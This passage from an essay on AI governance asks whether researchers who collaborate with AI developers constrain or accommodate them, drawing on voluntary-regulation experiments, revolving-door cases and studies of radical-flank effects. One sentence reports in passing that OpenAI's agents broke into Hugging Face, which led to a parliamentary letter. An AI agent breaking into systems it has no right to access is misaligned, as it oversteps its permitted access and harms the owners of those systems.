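This is a good reason for some researchers to seek access, but it doesn't show that what they learn will reach a regulator. Working closely with companies could also narrow the questions researchers ask. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that only 4% of companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses. But only 6% of academic papers did, so keeping away from companies does not seem to be enough to ensure that researchers study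 neglected questions.

### Can voluntary schemes delay law?

A stronger counter-reply from critics is that researchers who improve voluntary schemes may reduce the demand for law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this idea on voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary program and asked again. Depending on the version, either half or all of the industry promised to use either 30% or 70% recycled plastic. Even modest programs reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation, especially when every company joined.

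Malhotra (2019) reports that in simulations based on these experiments, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without self-regulation, 16% when the whole industry made a weak promise, and 4% when it made a strong one. A researcher who persuades the last reluctant developer to sign a weak pledge could therefore do more to prevent a law than one who improves a pledge that few companies have signed. A strong pledge reduces the demand for law even further, but if companies keep it, it also leaves less harm for a law to prevent. In a theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the possibility of self-regulation likewise saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

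AI may differ from plastic packaging. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a poll of American voters, 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. Voters also preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones, by 62% to 24%. By then, developers had been making voluntary commitments for about three years, and these commitments had clearly not satisfied the public. But the poll cannot show whether support for regulation would have been higher without them, or whether lawmakers would have acted sooner.

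Voluntary schemes can also prepare the way for law. Developers wrote safety frameworks before California required them, so legislators could make companies follow documents that already existed. Researchers who helped with the early frameworks may have delayed a law, made a better one possible, or both. Malhotra suggests that outsiders audit what companies do under voluntary programs and tell the media. Researchers could do that without helping to write the companies' commitments.

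### Four kinds of collaboration

The 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues has 24 authors, eight of whom listed an affiliation with a developer (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab). The licenses it discussed would constrain developers if a regulator could refuse to grant them, but they could also become the kind of barrier to competitors that Stigler described.

By December 2026, California had adopted versions of some of the paper's milder ideas, such as reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers, but neither the EU nor the three American states with frontier AI laws required a license that depended on a model's safety. A critic could say that the companies had gained a reputation for responsibility from a proposal that placed no burden on them. A defender could reply that the paper made it harder for them to dismiss licensing as the idea of people who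 did not understand AI. That reply is weaker because the paper did not commit the companies to support licensing.

Whether the paper constrained developers or accommodated them depends more on what happened after publication than on who wrote it. It constrained them to the extent that lawmakers used its arguments to adopt rules that developers opposed, and accommodated them if companies cited it as a sign of good faith while lobbying against the measures it discussed. Lobbying records and the companies' letters to legislators could help show which happened.

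The effect of helping to draft a voluntary code can depend greatly on whether the code is backed by penalties. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code gave the Commission a detailed standard to check companies against, under a law with large fines. Britain's Dumfries House Principles carry no penalties, so an expert who improved their wording would have given officials nothing to enforce.

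Drafters without a law behind them could still make a code constrain companies more by writing promises that outsiders can check, publishing what each company asked them to change, and recommending a date by which legislation should replace the code. Their work would be accommodation if they removed demanding provisions to keep companies involved and then presented the weakened code as a reason not to legislate.

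Politicians do not always accept a voluntary code as a substitute for law. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee in Britain's House of Commons, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and whether ministers were considering new legal requirements. She raised both questions in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

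Some secrecy is reasonable when outsiders evaluate a model under a confidentiality agreement, since publishing ways around its safeguards would help criminals. But the developer can also advertise that outsiders tested the model while the agreement prevents them from saying that it failed. The evaluators would then be helping the company mislead the public.

An agreement with a developer is compatible with constraining that developer if it lets evaluators report serious dangers to a regulator and tell the public what they were not allowed to examine. It should also let them correct the company if it misrepresents their findings. Even then, the developer can refuse the next test. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute in September 2026. The news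 coverage does the company a little harm, but only a law could have made Anthropic submit the model.

A researcher on secondment to a developer works inside the company for a limited time and then returns to their usual employer. They can learn things that would not appear in any document, such as whether managers listen to the safety team when a release date is near. This strengthens constraint on the developer if the researcher is allowed to use that knowledge later to advise a regulator or design better rules.

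Whether the defense covers governance researchers depends largely on who directs their work. Remmelt Ellen, a critic of safety work inside AI companies, argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that managers can tell employees to do research they never agreed to do, and fire them if they refuse. A secondee whose home institution pays their salary can refuse and return to that institution. The arrangement looks much more like accommodation if the company pays the salary, assigns the researcher to its lobbying team, and forbids them to discuss anything they learned. A permanent job offer halfway through the secondment would also give them a reason to please the company.

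### Money, access and careers

According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for a big technology company or received funding or awards from one. Ties this common are weak evidence about any one person, but they could affect which questions researchers across the field consider worth asking.

According to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which examines research on language processing, an academic who is also affiliated with a company has a conflict of interest by definition but does not necessarily act on it. They may want data or expensive equipment that a university can't provide. Readers still need to know about the conflict so they can check the work more carefully.

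A researcher who takes no money from a developer but depends on its data may soften a criticism to keep access, and nobody else would know. A written agreement that the developer cannot withdraw access because of a finding would reduce this pressure.

Career ties are easier to document. Carnegie's November 2026 report on California's law, *Trust but Verify*, lists 13 writers and five advisers. Footnotes disclose that six of them had since changed jobs:

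- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Carnegie's former president, went to Anthropic.
- Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, went to OpenAI.
- Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins went to Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.
- Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services.
- Marta Ziosi went to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization.

Cuéllar made the most prominent move. On August 4, three months before the report came out, Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Anthropic had made him its first chief global affairs officer. Pho (2026), in *Who is Tino Cuéllar*, describes him as a former California Supreme Court justice who is now Anthropic's global face. According to the footnotes, Cuéllar and Ball finished their work on the report before they moved.

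These moves do not show that the report favors developers, and the stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports it recommends would burden them. Only two of the six people went to developers, and one went to the state office that is supposed to receive the companies' reports. A reader could check for bias by comparing drafts from before and after the job discussions began to see whether any recommendations became weaker without a stated reason.

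The British government had to decide how to handle a similar conflict while it was happening. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research, much of it involving AI. According to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026), officials learned on July 31 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. In August they agreed that he could stay if he took no part in decisions that might benefit the company. The public learned of the job on September 2, and two days later Onwurah called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned on September 6, writing that he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work.

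Clifford was to remain as chair until November 6, under stricter terms. ARIA could not form partnerships with Anthropic during that period, and it had to report to the government every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. None of this implies that Clifford did anything improper. But recusal works best when a conflict affects only a few decisions, and much of ARIA's work could affect an AI company.

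In September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as a director. fnnews (2026) reports that Christiano, who had designed the US government's tests of advanced models, remained a senior technical adviser to a government safety office. It also reports that the appointment fed suspicions that companies recruit such people to influence policy. The appointment may also have given OpenAI a director who can recognize a serious test. His response if the company wanted to release a model that failed such a test would be much better evidence than the appointment.

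Larger counts have the same limitation. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, has tracked more than 100 senior members of the Biden administration who later joined AI companies. The count shows that AI companies employ many well-connected people, but not how those people behaved in office.

Money and career ties can also overlap. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Jason Matheny, a White House official, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University research center to help write AI policy. Both had ties to a nonprofit that received money from a major investor in Anthropic. They used a program that exists because the government struggles to hire specialists. To show that the investor benefited, someone would have to identify a policy that favored Anthropic and that officials without those ties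 would probably have rejected.

### Insiders and campaigners

Another defense of collaboration is that insiders and outside campaigners help each other. Campaigners pressure a company to act, and insiders then offer it a solution it can accept. If so, people like Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a halt, might both benefit from their disagreement.

*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016) describes a game in which two companies collect data about internet users. A cooperative activist can work with only one of them, and a confrontational activist then attacks the other. In an online experiment, people playing the companies offered the cooperative activist more when the threatened attack was worse. This supports the idea that a researcher can get better terms from a developer if campaigners are putting pressure on it.

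The same experiment gives critics two reasons to worry. Working with the cooperative activist protected a company from attack, so a developer might seek out researchers for the same protection. Both activists also favored the company that already had a privacy policy, and that company offered less. A developer with a reputation for caring about safety might get researchers' help for smaller concessions.

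Campaigners may also affect what the public thinks of moderates, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants. In the climate change experiment, participants read about one group and then about a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 73 when the first group damaged property and threw stones at cars, compared with 69 when the first group held peaceful marches. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison. The other experiment, about animal rights, gave a similar result.

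But only radical tactics had this effect on support. It made no significant difference whether the first group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year or phase out some uses over 15 years. Groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI US make demands that many people consider radical, but they brief lawmakers, which is hardly a radical tactic. The results therefore give little reason to think that a demand to halt AI makes moderate researchers more popular. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that reading about two groups in quick succession may exaggerate the contrast between them.

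Evidence from real protests is weaker and more mixed. For *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, Social Change Lab surveyed the same people before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week blocking a motorway. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, but other events that week could have contributed, and opinion showed signs of becoming more polarized.

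Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists*, analyzed 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments about two climate groups in Germany, the moderate Fridays for Future and Last Generation, which blocked roads. More coverage of Last Generation was associated with more support for Fridays for Future in articles and in comments on left-leaning outlets, but less support in comments on right-leaning ones. These associations were short-lived. If AI protests had a similar effect, moderates could lose votes they need in a legislature where bills require support from both sides.

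The main objection to the idea that insiders and campaigners help each other is that insiders often gain access by disowning campaigners. *They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, suggests that insiders have an incentive to do this. Radical climate protests increased support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions instead of endorsing them. Insiders might therefore benefit from campaigners while making the campaigners' work harder.

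Whether the defense applies depends largely on what the insiders disown. The Austrian moderates rejected actions such as vandalism. An AI researcher could similarly condemn a blockade and still say publicly that AI might kill everyone, if they believe it. Alfour complains that many people in AI policy don't say this, and the experiment doesn't justify their silence.

In a debate about whether *safety researchers should take a public stance*, a researcher at an AI company replied that such public statements would probably go unnoticed or be "costly to my ability to have an impact inside the lab". The researcher also disagreed with the statements, and argued that people can have an impact inside a company, depending on the person, the role and the company. Ellen thinks the company gains more from employing safety researchers than they do from working there, because looking serious about safety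 helps it recruit idealistic staff, lobby politicians and attract customers.

Both could be right about different people. An insider who persuades a company to delay a dangerous release has achieved something an outside campaigner might not have. An insider who stays silent for years to preserve their influence, and never uses it for anything the company would object to, has given the company what Ellen describes and got nothing in return. Outsiders usually can't tell these two apart, since companies rarely publish their internal arguments. Insiders could help by deciding in advance what would make them resign or speak out, and telling someone outside the company.
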